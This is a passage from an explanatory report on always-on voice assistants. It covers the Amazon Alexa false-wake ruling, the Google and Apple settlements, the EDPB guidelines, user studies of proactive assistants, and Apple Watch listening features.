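Tesoriero's state claim stops in 2021 because Lasnik held that she had implicitly consented to any later recordings. By the time she sued, she knew about false wakes, and she went on living with the device and using it. If other courts follow this rule, household members will lose protection as they learn how the device works, and could keep that protection only by persuading the owner to unplug the speaker or by moving out.

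The surviving claims differ in strength. Lasnik let the Florida and Maryland claims continue mainly because Amazon hadn't analyzed those states' laws separately, so their survival is little evidence of who would win at trial. On the federal claims, Amazon argued that it did not intercept anything intentionally and that the plaintiffs couldn't reasonably expect their conversations to go unrecorded. Lasnik replied that Amazon had sold the devices knowing that about one recording in 100 would be a false wake, and he left both points for trial without ruling that false wakes are illegal.

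Amazon also said that false-wake recordings are often too short or garbled to count as private conversations. Lasnik saw some merit in this under Washington law but thought someone would have to examine the recordings one by one. Their length could matter a good deal, since Dubois and colleagues found that most misactivations lasted four seconds or less.

### Why the consumer-protection claims failed

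Washington's Consumer Protection Act requires a plaintiff to prove that an unfair or deceptive practice injured their business or property. Whether a practice is deceptive depends on the overall impression it gives a reasonable consumer. Amazon told customers during registration that false wakes could happen, so Lasnik held that it had not deceived them about this.

The plaintiffs also complained that Amazon never disclosed how often false wakes occurred. Amazon had called them "exceedingly rare" internally, but the plaintiffs couldn't show that it had told customers so. It had decided against publicly describing them as "very rare" because most people would eventually experience one. Lasnik concluded that Amazon's silence about the rate didn't make any of its statements deceptive.

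The plaintiffs made a similar complaint about the audio an Echo sends from just before the wake word. Amazon's FAQ had mentioned "a few seconds" of this audio since 2014. Schönherr and colleagues measured half a second, so customers who read the FAQ would have overestimated the amount.

Lasnik was less sure about what Amazon did with false wakes afterwards. By 2019, Amazon was telling customers that their voice history included false wakes and that employees reviewed a very small sample of requests. Lasnik assumed that its disclosures had been misleading for some of the earlier period. He also assumed that Amazon had failed to delete some audio when customers asked, and that its promise to delete was misleading because it kept the transcripts. He didn't need to decide whether these assumptions were true, because none of the plaintiffs had tried to delete a recording and Amazon had undisputed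 evidence that nobody had reviewed the false wakes on their accounts. The plaintiffs also offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures, so misleading ones could not have caused them a loss.

Amazon's published explanations defeated the charge of deception, even though customers didn't have to read them. But they did not establish consent from Tesoriero, who hadn't accepted them. Disclosure protects a company fairly well against claims by the person who sets up the speaker, but much less against claims by anyone else in the room.

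The order gives no fixed retention period for false wakes. The plaintiffs called the retention indefinite, and Lasnik accepted that Amazon had disclosed keeping Alexa data and using it to improve its services. From 2019 at the latest, Amazon told customers that it kept false wakes in the same history as real requests, where they could delete them. At least under the settings described in the case, an unrequested recording therefore stayed until someone noticed and deleted it.

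### The attempt to revive the class claims

The March order undid much of what the plaintiffs had won in July 2025. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reported that Lasnik had allowed registered users to pursue the consumer-protection claim as a class, a group whose members sue together. Amazon asked an appeals court to review that decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025), Amazon objected that the class included every registered user who might have been recorded, including people with no right to sue.

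After losing the consumer-protection claim, the plaintiffs asked Lasnik to reinstate it. They argued that he had ignored competing evidence when he decided that Amazon clearly disclosed accidental activations (Riley, *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims*, April 15, 2026). Amazon opposed the motion in May, and it is apparently still pending. Unless it succeeds, a case brought on behalf of Alexa users across the country will go forward with the individual wiretap claims of three people.

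### Whose consent a recording needs

Recording laws differ in how many participants in a conversation must consent. Under a one-party rule, such as the federal one, one participant's consent is enough unless the recording serves a criminal or otherwise wrongful purpose. Under an all-party rule, such as California's for confidential conversations, everyone must consent. If the owner of an always-on assistant has breakfast with two visitors, the owner's consent covers the whole conversation under a one-party rule, but an all-party rule requires the visitors' consent too. If the owner then leaves the room and the visitors keep talking, the owner's consent is not enough under either rule, because the owner is no longer part of the conversation. A bystander's protection can therefore depend on who else is speaking, which is hard to determine with a microphone. The federal rule may yet weaken Tesoriero's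 case, since her husband accepted Amazon's terms and was presumably a party to many of the conversations at issue. Lasnik's list of Amazon's arguments against the federal claims doesn't include this one.

### The Google and Apple settlements

The case against Google was settled before any court decided who was right. Asif Kumandan, Melissa Spurr and Spurr's child sued in July 2019, and the court later combined their case with two others. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*, the plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people who had neither said its wake phrase nor started it by hand, and that Google used and disclosed these recordings, partly to improve speech recognition. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) also reports an allegation that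 Google did this to send people targeted advertising. Google denied all the allegations.

On October 13, 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave final approval to a $68 million settlement and overruled seven objections. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* that about 1.49 million people had filed claims. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million in fees, plus $1 million in costs. Payments could not begin until the court also entered a formal judgment.

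The settlement covers two classes for the period from May 18, 2016 to March 19, 2026:

- The purchaser class consists of people in the United States with a linked Google account who bought a device made by Google. Rijo expects them to receive roughly $18 to $56 each.
- The privacy class consists of Google Assistant users and members of their households whose communications Google obtained through a "False Accept" or disclosed to an outside reviewer. They should receive about $2 to $10.

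The payments don't depend on how much Google recorded. A buyer gets four points per device, for up to three devices, and a member of the privacy class gets one point. A buyer whose device never misactivated can therefore receive several times as much as a roommate whom another device recorded. This probably reflects the strength of the legal claims. In July 2022, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify three classes. The court eventually certified only the purchasers, on claims of breach of contract and unfair competition, and refused to certify a class of users with recordings from False Accepts.

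The definition of a False Accept is also narrower than that of a misactivation. It covers only cases in which the device detected a wake phrase that nobody had spoken. Read literally, it excludes activations caused by the Home Mini's phantom touches or by a television character saying "Hey Google".

Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a similar case, according to the finance site Parameter. Owners of Apple devices alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after unintended activations and that Apple had disclosed them to third parties. The settlement covered people in the United States who had owned or bought a Siri device between September 2014 and the end of 2024 and had confidential conversations recorded after such an activation. Apple denied wrongdoing.

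A settlement ends a lawsuit without establishing whether the allegations were true. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of losing $500 million at trial and expects to spend $20 million on its defense, going to trial would cost it $70 million on average (0.1 × 500 + 20). It would therefore save money by settling for $68 million even if it had done nothing wrong. The plaintiffs may accept because they could otherwise get nothing. Google had asked for summary judgment in February 2025, but the parties settled, so there was never a trial on how often its devices misactivated or what it did with the recordings.

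### The European guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data-protection authorities of the European Union's member states, adopted its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) after a public consultation. The guidelines are the regulators' interpretation of the law, not a ruling against any company. They are based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the older e-Privacy Directive, which governs access to information on people's devices.

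Under the directive, a company normally needs a person's consent before it stores or reads information on their device, but not for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the person has requested. By the EDPB's reading, a request to add milk to a list lets the assistant process the speech to add the milk. The company needs consent to store or read information on the device for any other purpose, such as advertising. This ties the invocation to the purpose of the request, whereas Lasnik considered only whether the speaker had agreed to the recording.

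The EDPB advises that a company which becomes aware that it has collected personal data through an accidental activation should check whether it has a valid legal basis for each use of the data, and delete the data if it has none. This advice is weak because it depends on the company noticing the mistake. The EDPB gives quality reviews as an example of how this might happen, and a company that reviews fewer recordings will presumably discover fewer mistakes.

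The wake-word check on Amazon's servers could arguably count as awareness too, since Amazon learns from a failed check that the sound probably wasn't meant for Alexa. The plaintiffs in Garner complained that Amazon kept and used recordings from false wakes even after confirming that nobody had intended them for the device. The outcome under Washington's consumer law depended largely on what Amazon had disclosed. Under the EDPB's approach, Amazon would also need a legal basis for keeping each recording.

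The EDPB also considers that keeping personal data until the user asks for its deletion is incompatible with the GDPR, which lets a company keep data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires.

According to CMS's summary, *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*, the guidelines also distinguish registered users from non-registered users, who knowingly talk to someone else's assistant, and accidental users, who may not know that an assistant is present. The EDPB wants designers to filter out background voices where possible, so that the assistant records only its user. That is reasonable for a wake-word speaker, but an assistant that takes notes on conversations, as some watches now do, would miss what the other people said.

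### Counting false wakes from court records

The Garner order contains the closest thing to a field measurement of false wakes. The plaintiffs cited evidence of hundreds of millions of them since Alexa's introduction, or an average of one to three per device per month. Lasnik also recorded that an Alexa device checks about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word and falsely wakes about once in every million checks. That is about 2.4 false wakes a month, within the plaintiffs' range.

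If false wakes make up 1% of recordings, as the US District Court for the Western District of Washington stated, the average device makes 100 to 300 recordings a month, or roughly three to ten a day. This is close to the six to ten daily requests assumed earlier for an ordinary household. But one to three false wakes a month is far below the laboratory rate. At the rate Schönherr and colleagues measured for "Alexa", a speaker that hears four hours of speech a day would misactivate about 41 times a month.

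Several things could explain a gap of more than tenfold. Many Alexa devices probably sit in rooms where people say little, and Amazon may have improved its detectors since 2020. It is also unclear from the order how false wakes were identified. If Amazon counted only the ones its servers rejected, it would have missed those that passed both checks, which made up about half of false wakes for many wake words in the laboratory.

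An average per device also hides large differences between homes. Lasnik observed that a household with a family member called Alexa, or a Lexus in the driveway, might have false wakes every day. To estimate a typical household's rate, researchers would need a representative sample of homes and the hours of speech in each, but the figures in the order come from evidence that the two sides gathered to win a case.

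Company records are even less informative about bystanders. Lasnik refused to let the unregistered users sue as a class partly because, as MLex reported, they had no way to determine how many unauthorized recordings Amazon had made of each person. Alexa doesn't require speakers to sign in or prove who they are, so a recording belongs to an account no matter whose voice is on it. The 1.49 million claims against Google don't show who was recorded either, because buyers could claim without evidence that Google had ever recorded them.

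A false wake leaves a recording as evidence, but people who suspect that an assistant has been reading their messages in the background may have much less to show a court. In July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of secretly tracking people's email, chats and video calls through Gemini. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs hadn't given enough detail about what data Google had accessed, though the judge allowed them to try again.

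## Surveys and simulations of what users expect

Judge Lasnik had to decide what a few people had agreed to by living with an Alexa device. Researchers have asked more broadly what people think these devices do and what they would let a more active one do. The two most relevant studies of always-on assistants seem to conflict. People in a survey refused nearly half of the services such an assistant might offer, but almost everyone in a simulation said they would adopt one.

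### What owners believed about their recordings

For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. During the survey, a browser extension played five randomly chosen recordings from each owner's account, so the owners were judging things that they or someone else in the house had actually said.

At the time, both companies kept recordings until the owner deleted them. Only 48% of the owners knew this, while 41% thought the companies kept recordings temporarily, 4% thought they kept none, and 6% were unsure. More than half (56%) didn't know that they could look through their recordings online. Of the 51 who knew, three looked through them regularly.

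Everyone in this survey controlled a speaker and had used it at least 30 times, so people who only live with one presumably know even less.

Most owners thought their own recordings were harmless, and 55% wouldn't have deleted any of the ones they heard. They still objected to how long the companies kept the recordings. Storage for a week was acceptable for 91% of recordings, but permanent storage was unacceptable for 47%. Quality checks by a computer were unacceptable for 15% of recordings, quality checks by an employee for 31%, and promotional offers from other companies for 65%. Malkin and colleagues relate this to contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in a given setting. Many owners didn't regard asking for a song or the weather as permission for much else.

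The paper also concludes that owners are more protective of children's and guests' voices than of their own. This is plausible, but the numbers are small. Of the 52 people who wanted to delete at least one recording, seven mentioned a child's voice and four mentioned a guest's.

Owners in the survey judged more than 10% of the recordings to be accidental, because the device had picked up noise, a television or speech meant for someone else. That is ten times Amazon's figure of 1% in the Garner order, even though the extension had already removed recordings that Amazon or Google had marked as mistakes. The sample included at most 580 recordings, and an owner can't always tell from a short clip what the speaker intended, but the gap supports the suspicion that Amazon's figure for false wakes is too low.

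### Pressing a button and being overheard

*Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* describes 11 focus groups with 65 staff members from two American universities. Forty-three of them used an assistant on a phone, at home or both. The moderators asked about phone assistants first and then about smart speakers. Near the end, they showed an Amazon commercial for the Echo Show, which has a screen and a camera.

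Participants became more uneasy as the discussion moved from phones to speakers to cameras. Some liked having to start the assistant on their phone themselves. One said, "If you have to trigger it, it's not creepy." Another didn't think Siri was listening because it required pressing the home button.

That participant also counted saying "Okay, Google" as a trigger, treating the wake word like the button. Others thought wake-word speakers were always listening, often because they had experienced a misactivation. One had moved an Echo out of the bedroom after it responded during a conversation about a son named Max. After the commercial, people in nearly all the groups used the word "creepy". Their main objection was to Drop-In, a feature that lets approved contacts open an audio or video connection without anyone answering.

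These discussions can't isolate the effect of the button. A phone usually belongs to one person, while a speaker sits in a shared room, and the Echo Show also has a camera. Several participants said their phone assistant didn't work well, so they may have worried about it less because they rarely used it. The moderators also introduced the devices in order of how much they could capture, which may have encouraged people to say their concern rose steadily.

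Many people don't distinguish between listening for a name and recording everything. *What's up with Privacy?* (Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati, 2017) surveyed 51 students, almost all of them Echo owners, and reported that privacy concerns rose after the students were told that the devices always listen. However, repeating a question right after telling people something alarming tends to change their answers. In the focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), young people still described wake-word detection as constant listening. One suspected that Siri might listen even when nobody clicks the microphone icon, and push-to-talk can't reassure people who don't believe that the button controls the microphone.

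### A survey about an imaginary assistant

In January 2019, Tabassum and colleagues asked 178 American adults to imagine a smart speaker that needs no wake word and offers help based on the conversations around it. Each participant listened to about two minutes of a real conversation in someone's home, from recordings linguists had collected, and imagined being one of the people talking. Participants then proposed at least three services the speaker could offer. For each one, they said how useful it was, how comfortable they were with it, and whether they would let the speaker use the conversation to provide it.

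The researchers analyzed 517 services. People would refuse to share the conversation for 47% of them, share part of it for 25% and share all of it for 28%. About 30% of people refused sharing for every service they had thought of, 39% allowed it for every one, and the rest allowed it for some and refused it for others. Opinions are so divided that any default setting would be wrong for many households, and one setting might not suit two people in the same household.

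People rated 77% of the services slightly or very useful, which is unsurprising because they had come up with them. So they didn't refuse mainly because the services seemed useless. They often wanted the result but didn't want to share the conversation to get it.

In a statistical model, four things predicted whether someone would allow a service. The table shows the model's coefficients converted into odds by raising e to the power of each one.

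| Difference between two answers | Odds of a more permissive decision |
|---|---|
| One more point of comfort with the service | 2.0 times as high |
| One more point of usefulness | 1.8 times as high |
| One more point of sensitivity of the conversation | 0.8 times as high |
| The person owns a smart speaker | 2.1 times as high |

Comfort is a less informative predictor than it looks, because asking whether someone is comfortable sharing a conversation is close to asking whether they would share it. Usefulness and ownership are more informative. Once the model accounted for these four factors, the conversation topic, the type of service, the speakers' relationship, and the participant's age, gender and education made no significant difference. The topic still mattered indirectly, because people considered conversations about health much more sensitive than those about food, travel or shopping.

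Existing assistants could already provide most of the services on request. Recommendations made up 41%, general information 25%, and keeping track of things, such as reminders and calendar entries, 15%. Only 48 of the 517 services involved buying something, making an appointment or contacting someone.

This may explain some of the reluctance. If an assistant can already add milk to the list when someone asks, an always-on version saves the household only a short request, but it hears everything else they say. The trade-off looks better if the assistant can do something nobody would have thought to request. Tabassum and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have grasped everything such a system could offer. Today's agents can do far more than the speakers people had in mind in 2019, so the survey may understate both the benefits people would see now and their fears.

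### A simulated assistant

Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022), in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, simulated a proactive assistant. They recruited 23 pairs of people, mostly couples and relatives, to talk over a video call about cooking dinner, weekend plans and a vacation. The shared screen looked like a smart display. As each pair talked, a researcher looked up relevant information by hand and put it on the screen, usually 5 to 25 seconds after someone mentioned the subject.

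The team wanted to test runtime permissions, which an agent requests when it is about to use data or take an action. In the design they described to participants, the apps could hear the conversation but couldn't send any of it elsewhere without approval. If someone asked whether it was warm in Hawaii, for example, the screen would show a request for the weather app to share the word "Hawaii". The forecast would appear after someone said "allow".

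Each pair tried three designs:

| Design | How it worked | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | A request whenever an app wanted to share something | Everyone found it annoying |
| Rules | Requests also offered "always allow" and "always deny" for one app and one kind of information, such as locations | A greater sense of control, but nearly half were confused about some part of it |
| Learning | One or two requests per app, after which the assistant supposedly predicted the person's answers | Slightly more popular than Rules, though a sizable minority didn't want software to decide |

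Every pair started with the session that tested asking every time, which lasted only five minutes. The other two sessions lasted ten minutes each and came in random order. Some of the annoyance may therefore have come from getting used to the assistant, but people are unlikely to tolerate a design for a whole day in a kitchen if it irritates everyone within five minutes.

The confusion about Rules is more worrying for agents that work unattended, because "always allow" is a standing permission. Some people weren't sure whether they had approved the app permanently or only for the words they had just said. One assumed the choice would last only for the day. The designers meant it to last indefinitely, so someone thinking about one evening's plans could authorize months of sharing.

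During each session, an app also asked for information unrelated to its purpose. A bedtime-story app, for example, might ask for details from a discussion of weekend plans. People allowed fewer than a quarter of these requests. This is encouraging, but the requests were easy to spot. A dishonest weather app that asked for a location would look just like an honest one. Most participants also thought the odd requests were mistakes by the assistant rather than attempts to collect data.

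People approved most of the legitimate requests. When they refused one, it was usually because they didn't need the help, such as directions to somewhere they already knew. This creates a problem for the Learning design, because software can't determine from a refusal whether the person considers their location private or already knows the way.

The researchers described a fourth option, in which the assistant would approve every request automatically and let people check the decisions later. Many preferred this to everything they had tried. But a similar review screen was available during the Rules and Learning sessions, and only a minority opened it, mostly out of curiosity. Few speaker owners looked through their recordings either, so most people would probably choose this option and never check the decisions.

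### Worry about data and worry about actions

All but a few participants in the simulation said they would adopt a proactive assistant. They had concerns about data, especially bank details and gossip, but Malkin and colleagues report that it was much more common to worry that the assistant would do something they disapproved of, such as buying things, booking tickets or messaging their friends. One participant imagined a couple wondering aloud whether to cancel dinner, and the assistant canceling it before they had decided.

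This result suggests that perceiving and acting need separate permissions. If one switch lets an assistant both listen at breakfast and order groceries, someone who would happily let it listen has to refuse both or let it spend money too. With two switches, the assistant could hear that the milk has run out, show "milk?" on a screen and wait for an answer. Malkin and colleagues recommend something like this, with manual approval for anything that has consequences beyond displaying information.

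This doesn't mean that listening needs little control. The simulated assistant never bought or sent anything, so participants' worries about actions came from their imagination, but they were actually overheard for about 25 minutes, and nothing bad happened. An unwanted purchase shows up on a bank statement, but a person may never learn that a company has kept or shared something they said. When the researchers asked about reading a credit card number aloud near the assistant, only one participant thought the permission system alone would be enough. Others said they would leave the room or unplug the device.

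The earlier survey also produced the opposite ranking. When Tabassum and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions, 129 of the 178 mentioned privacy, while only 15 objected to an assistant making decisions or acting on their behalf. The questions probably account for much of the difference. The survey asked whether the assistant could use a conversation, which prompts answers about data. The simulation showed suggestions on a screen, and many participants came to see the permissions as a way to control those suggestions.

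It is therefore unclear which worry is greater, but they need different remedies. Of the 15 people in the survey who were uncomfortable with unprompted actions, eight would have accepted the service if the assistant asked them first. Asking for confirmation before each purchase would satisfy these people, but it wouldn't help someone who objects to a microphone that picks up every conversation in the kitchen.

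### Initiative within a conversation

People may also want an assistant to take the initiative mainly after they have started talking to it. *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (Völkel, Buschek and colleagues, 2021) asked 205 people to write both sides of conversations with a perfect assistant in everyday situations, such as finding a film or going to bed before an important meeting. Either the person or the assistant could speak first.

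The user started 92% of the 1,835 dialogues and named the assistant in the opening line of 73% of those. Yet 83% of the participants wrote at least one dialogue in which the assistant was proactive, for example by offering to book tickets after the user had asked when a film was showing. This suggests that once a user invokes the assistant, it can offer more than the user requested.

The exception was a scenario about loud music and sensitive neighbors, in which the assistant spoke first in 27% of dialogues. This makes sense, since people enjoying their music may not notice the problem. In most of the other scenarios, the user was the one who knew what was needed, so the choice of scenarios partly explains the high overall figure.

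The assistants in the dialogues also perceive much that nobody asked them to. Participants often gave the assistant knowledge of the user's habits or preferences (59%) or of the surroundings (71%). One assistant could tell when the neighbors came home, and another noticed an irregular heartbeat. A real assistant would need to have collected data beforehand to know such things. People imagining a perfect assistant can ignore that step, so the dialogues are better evidence of the help they would like than of the monitoring they would accept.

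### Why the survey and the simulation disagree

The disagreement between the survey and the simulation is smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because people were making different decisions. In the survey, they decided whether to allow individual uses of a conversation, and about 70% allowed at least one service. In the simulation, they decided whether they would adopt the assistant, and someone could adopt it and still refuse half of its requests.

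The studies also differed in almost every other respect:

| | Survey (2019) | Simulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 178 people online, 42.5% of them speaker owners | 46 people in pairs, 65% of them speaker users |
| Conversation | A recording of strangers | Their own, with a researcher listening |
| Subject | Health 32%, relationships 17%, food and entertainment 6% | Dinner, a weekend and a vacation |
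| Benefit | A service they had to imagine | Information on a screen within seconds |

The survey's estimates give a rough idea of how much some of these differences might matter. People allowed the assistant to use at least part of the conversation for 53% of services. If 65% of them had owned speakers, that share would have risen to about 57%. Making the conversations one point less sensitive would instead have raised it to about 59%, and making the services one point more useful, as from "slightly" to "very", would alone have raised it to about 67%. All three changes together would have raised it to roughly 75%.

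This calculation treats correlations as causes, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that the visible benefit probably mattered more than the larger share of speaker users. They also leave some of the result unexplained, because nearly everyone in the simulation was willing to adopt the assistant.

Recruitment may explain some of the rest. The simulation required people to spend 90 minutes on a recorded video call, and anyone who strongly disliked being overheard could choose not to apply. Malkin and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Participants were also talking to the people who had built the demonstration and were paying each pair $60, so they were less likely to refuse bluntly than they would be on an anonymous form.

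People should be more cautious when talking about their own lives than when listening to strangers. But the simulation used assigned topics, and planning an imaginary vacation in front of a researcher reveals less than a couple's breakfast conversation after they have forgotten about the device. The survey's recordings of strangers were more realistic in this respect.

People's stated preferences can also be a poor guide to their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices between pairs of email situations, picking the one in which they would rather have an AI system draft the message. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. They had mainly chosen help with emails that took effort to write.

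The paper overstates this result by calling it a complete inversion of people's preferences. Urgency and effort had nearly the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18 out of 4), and a rule based on people's actual choices predicted those choices with 61.3% accuracy, only slightly better than the 57.7% for a rule based on their stated priorities. People also chose between written descriptions, so nobody received a draft. The study gives some reason for caution about surveys, but it doesn't show that the people who refused services in 2019 would have accepted them in practice.

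The simulation paper gives two accounts of how participants felt about being overheard. Its results section reports that, on the whole, always-on listening didn't bother them, but its recommendations start from the observation that most were not comfortable with continuous listening, despite its convenience. The researchers deliberately gave few counts because the study was small, so readers can't check which description fits better. Both could be true if people liked the assistant during a planning session but didn't want it on all day.

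Malkin and colleagues suggest that the assistant should normally wait for a request, and that people should switch on continuous listening for a particular conversation or a short period. The user still invokes the assistant, but one invocation covers more than a single request. A couple could start a session before planning the week's meals and get suggestions without repeating a wake word. The session would need to end automatically, since five participants said they would forget to turn the listening off.

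### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly confirm that people want proactive help but worry about the monitoring it requires. They don't resolve the conflict between the survey and the simulation, because many rely on imagined products or very small groups of participants.

*Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a review of agents that listen to conversations and offer help, still cites the 2019 survey for its claim that fewer than half of people would be comfortable with such recording. The survey, however, measured comfort with individual services. People were uncomfortable 53% of the time, and the same person could accept one service and reject another.

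*REMORA* (2026), which presents a voice assistant for people who forget things, reports a newer survey of 50 people. In it, 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that listens with consent, and 92% were at least slightly concerned about the privacy of a system that stores conversations. The paper infers that people care about control over the record and not about the capture itself. The numbers don't establish this, since a "maybe" isn't agreement and a slight concern could be about the capture or about control over the record.

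People give more enthusiastic answers when researchers ask about usefulness. For *Sensible Agent* (2025), 40 people imagined themselves in various situations and wrote down what they would want an agent in augmented-reality glasses to do. The researchers counted them as wanting help in 937 of 960 cases, but this included any rating above the lowest of five. The participants were also rating their own ideas, and 34 of the 40 had used such headsets or glasses before. The 2019 survey also found high ratings for usefulness, but the same people then refused nearly half of the services, a reluctance that researchers can't detect unless they ask for permission.

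*ProAgent* (2025) tested a working system, and the 20 people who judged its help generally liked it. Nine in ten had never used a proactive assistant. Some complained that rival systems asked whether they needed help instead of just providing the information. They also didn't want suggestions merely because a relevant object was nearby. These preferences agree with the 2022 simulation, where people were happy to see useful information they hadn't requested as long as the assistant didn't act on it.

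Users' preference for being asked before an assistant acts seems fairly stable. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that users often prefer to confirm an action first but differ in how much initiative they want from an assistant. Those studies mainly used simulations and illustrated scenarios, so the people who expressed this preference had rarely dealt with the confirmations in actual use. Other researchers have since run permission experiments with software agents that carry out tasks.

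Researchers can now study reactions to real devices because some are on sale. In *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) collected 5,053 social media comments about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that automatically chooses when to record short clips and turns them into a searchable account of the day. Commenters in both English and Chinese compared it to dystopian fiction, asked whether recording strangers was legal, and said that privacy was already lost. Many also thought it could help people with dementia or memory loss.

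English-language commenters more often wrote about hackers, or about using the recordings to win arguments with partners and friends, while Chinese-language commenters more often mentioned employers and the state. Asking the wearer for permission would not address these concerns, which are about what other people might do with a searchable record. The comments concern only one product, though, and people who comment on a review haven't necessarily used the device. The study doesn't estimate how many people would accept it.

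Even surveys designed to compare wearers with bystanders may rely largely on respondents' imagination. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, only 23% of those answering as wearers had ever used such glasses. People who felt more responsible for others' privacy said they were more willing to disclose what they were recording and to use protective measures such as face blurring. The correlations ranged from about 0.25 to 0.62. However, they link one stated intention to another, so they provide little evidence of what people would do in real social situations.

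It is especially hard to study how ordinary people react to an agent with access to their accounts. *VisionClaw* (2026) tested an always-on agent for smart glasses on four members of the development team for about two months. The team judged it impractical to have outsiders connect their email, calendars, notes and cloud storage for a short study, and thought the privacy risks of continuous recording were easier to manage internally. These reasons are sensible, but the participants had built the agent, knew what it could access and had already decided it was worth trying.

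## Always-on devices in everyday use

Since November 2026, people have been able to use an always-on assistant in daily life without having built it themselves. That month, Apple added Live Rewind (the 15-second transcript) and Siri Recap (the summaries of the day's conversations) to test software for its two newest watches, the Series 12 and the Ultra 4. Apple had announced both features in September. They were still in beta in early December, and *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) listed them among the features still to come.

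Both features stay off until the wearer turns them on. Apple doesn't offer them to people under 18 or in China, and won't offer them in the European Union at first.

### How Siri Recap turns speech into a summary

A wearer can switch Siri Recap on and off by hand or schedule it by time or place, such as "only at work". A schedule is a standing permission, since one decision covers every conversation that falls within it. The watch notifies the wearer whenever a schedule starts or stops the feature.

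Apple describes what happens to the sound in between:

1. The microphones feed sound into the Secure Exclave, a compartment of the watch's chip that apps and the operating system can't read.
2. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to a similar compartment in the wearer's iPhone.
3. The iPhone turns the speech into text and condenses it to less than half its length, cutting filler, repetition and anything suggestive of tone.
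4. The iPhone sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI tasks, which by Apple's account neither store the text nor let the company read it.
5. The servers write a short summary and send it back, encrypted, to the phone and watch.

Context such as calendar events and the wearer's city goes to the servers along with the text, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). The wearer can have summaries deleted after one, three or seven days, but can also save them or export them to other apps, where Apple's time limit presumably no longer applies.

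Apple says that the features create no audio recordings and that Recap produces no transcript. Both statements are accurate about what is left at the end, but the devices first hold the sound for a while, and the iPhone transcribes the conversation before summarizing it. Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, called the claim about recordings disingenuous, because other Apple documentation describes the devices as recording audio and then deleting it. Much of this dispute is about the word "recording". Recap perceives whatever speech it can make out while it is on, keeps a summary, and takes no further action.

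The software is also designed not to label speakers, even as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", although a name spoken aloud can end up in the summary. It is meant to omit financial data, government identification numbers, login details, hateful speech and language that promotes self-harm, but Apple warns that the filter may miss some of this. Apple's examples of what the filter removes don't include health, which people in the survey by Tabassum and colleagues considered an especially sensitive topic.

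### Pressing the button after the words

If a friend takes 20 seconds to read out a shopping list and the wearer double-presses the watch's crown as the friend finishes, Live Rewind shows only the last 15 seconds. Any items read out in the first 5 seconds are lost.

Live Rewind on the Apple Watch shows the previous 15 seconds of sound as text, so the watch must have captured that sound before the user asked for it. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) describes a 15-second buffer that new sound continuously overwrites, and TechSpot gives the same account. Apple says that Live Rewind "only activates" on a deliberate double press, but this is true only of the text, because the watch is already listening.

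Push-to-talk starts capturing speech when the user presses the button, whereas Live Rewind captures it before the press. Invocation therefore limits what speech the watch keeps and what it does with it, but not what it perceives.

Wake-word speakers already do this to a small extent. An Echo sends Amazon half a second of sound from before the wake word, but only to check that the device was called, and the user's request comes afterwards. Live Rewind, by contrast, is designed to use the earlier sound.

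The watch still strictly limits what is kept, since keeping someone's exact words permanently takes two deliberate acts. If the buffer runs for 16 waking hours, 57,600 seconds of sound pass through it. A wearer who presses four times turns at most 60 of those seconds into text, or about 0.1%. The text disappears from the watch about 30 seconds after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it, either of which sends it to Apple's servers.

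The chime, the full-screen animation and the microphone symbol all come too late for the people who said the words to take anything back. They may not notice the chime either. Cox found it quiet and sometimes inaudible to people in the middle of a conversation, and in one café he couldn't hear it himself.

A clip-on recorder that takes in sound only after its wearer presses a button gives people nearby a chance to see the press, or a recording light, before they say anything they would regret. However, it can't recover the remark that made the wearer reach for it, which is the one thing Live Rewind does well. Once running, it can also record an hour of everyone's voices, while Live Rewind keeps at most 15 seconds of speech, as text.

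| | Recorder that starts at a press | Live Rewind | Siri Recap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes in sound | After the press | All the time while enabled | All the time while on |
| When the wearer has to act | Before the words | After the words | When switching it on or setting a schedule |
| What can remain | Audio of everything until someone stops it | Up to 15 seconds of text per press | A summary |
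| What others can notice | The press, perhaps a light | A chime and an animation | Nothing |

A bystander who mainly wants to avoid a long, exact record might prefer to sit beside Live Rewind, while one who wants to know they are being recorded before they speak would be better off with the recorder, if they notice it. A CNN reporter points out in a review of Siri Recap that recording lights are not always easy to see.

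### Recaps in a café and at home

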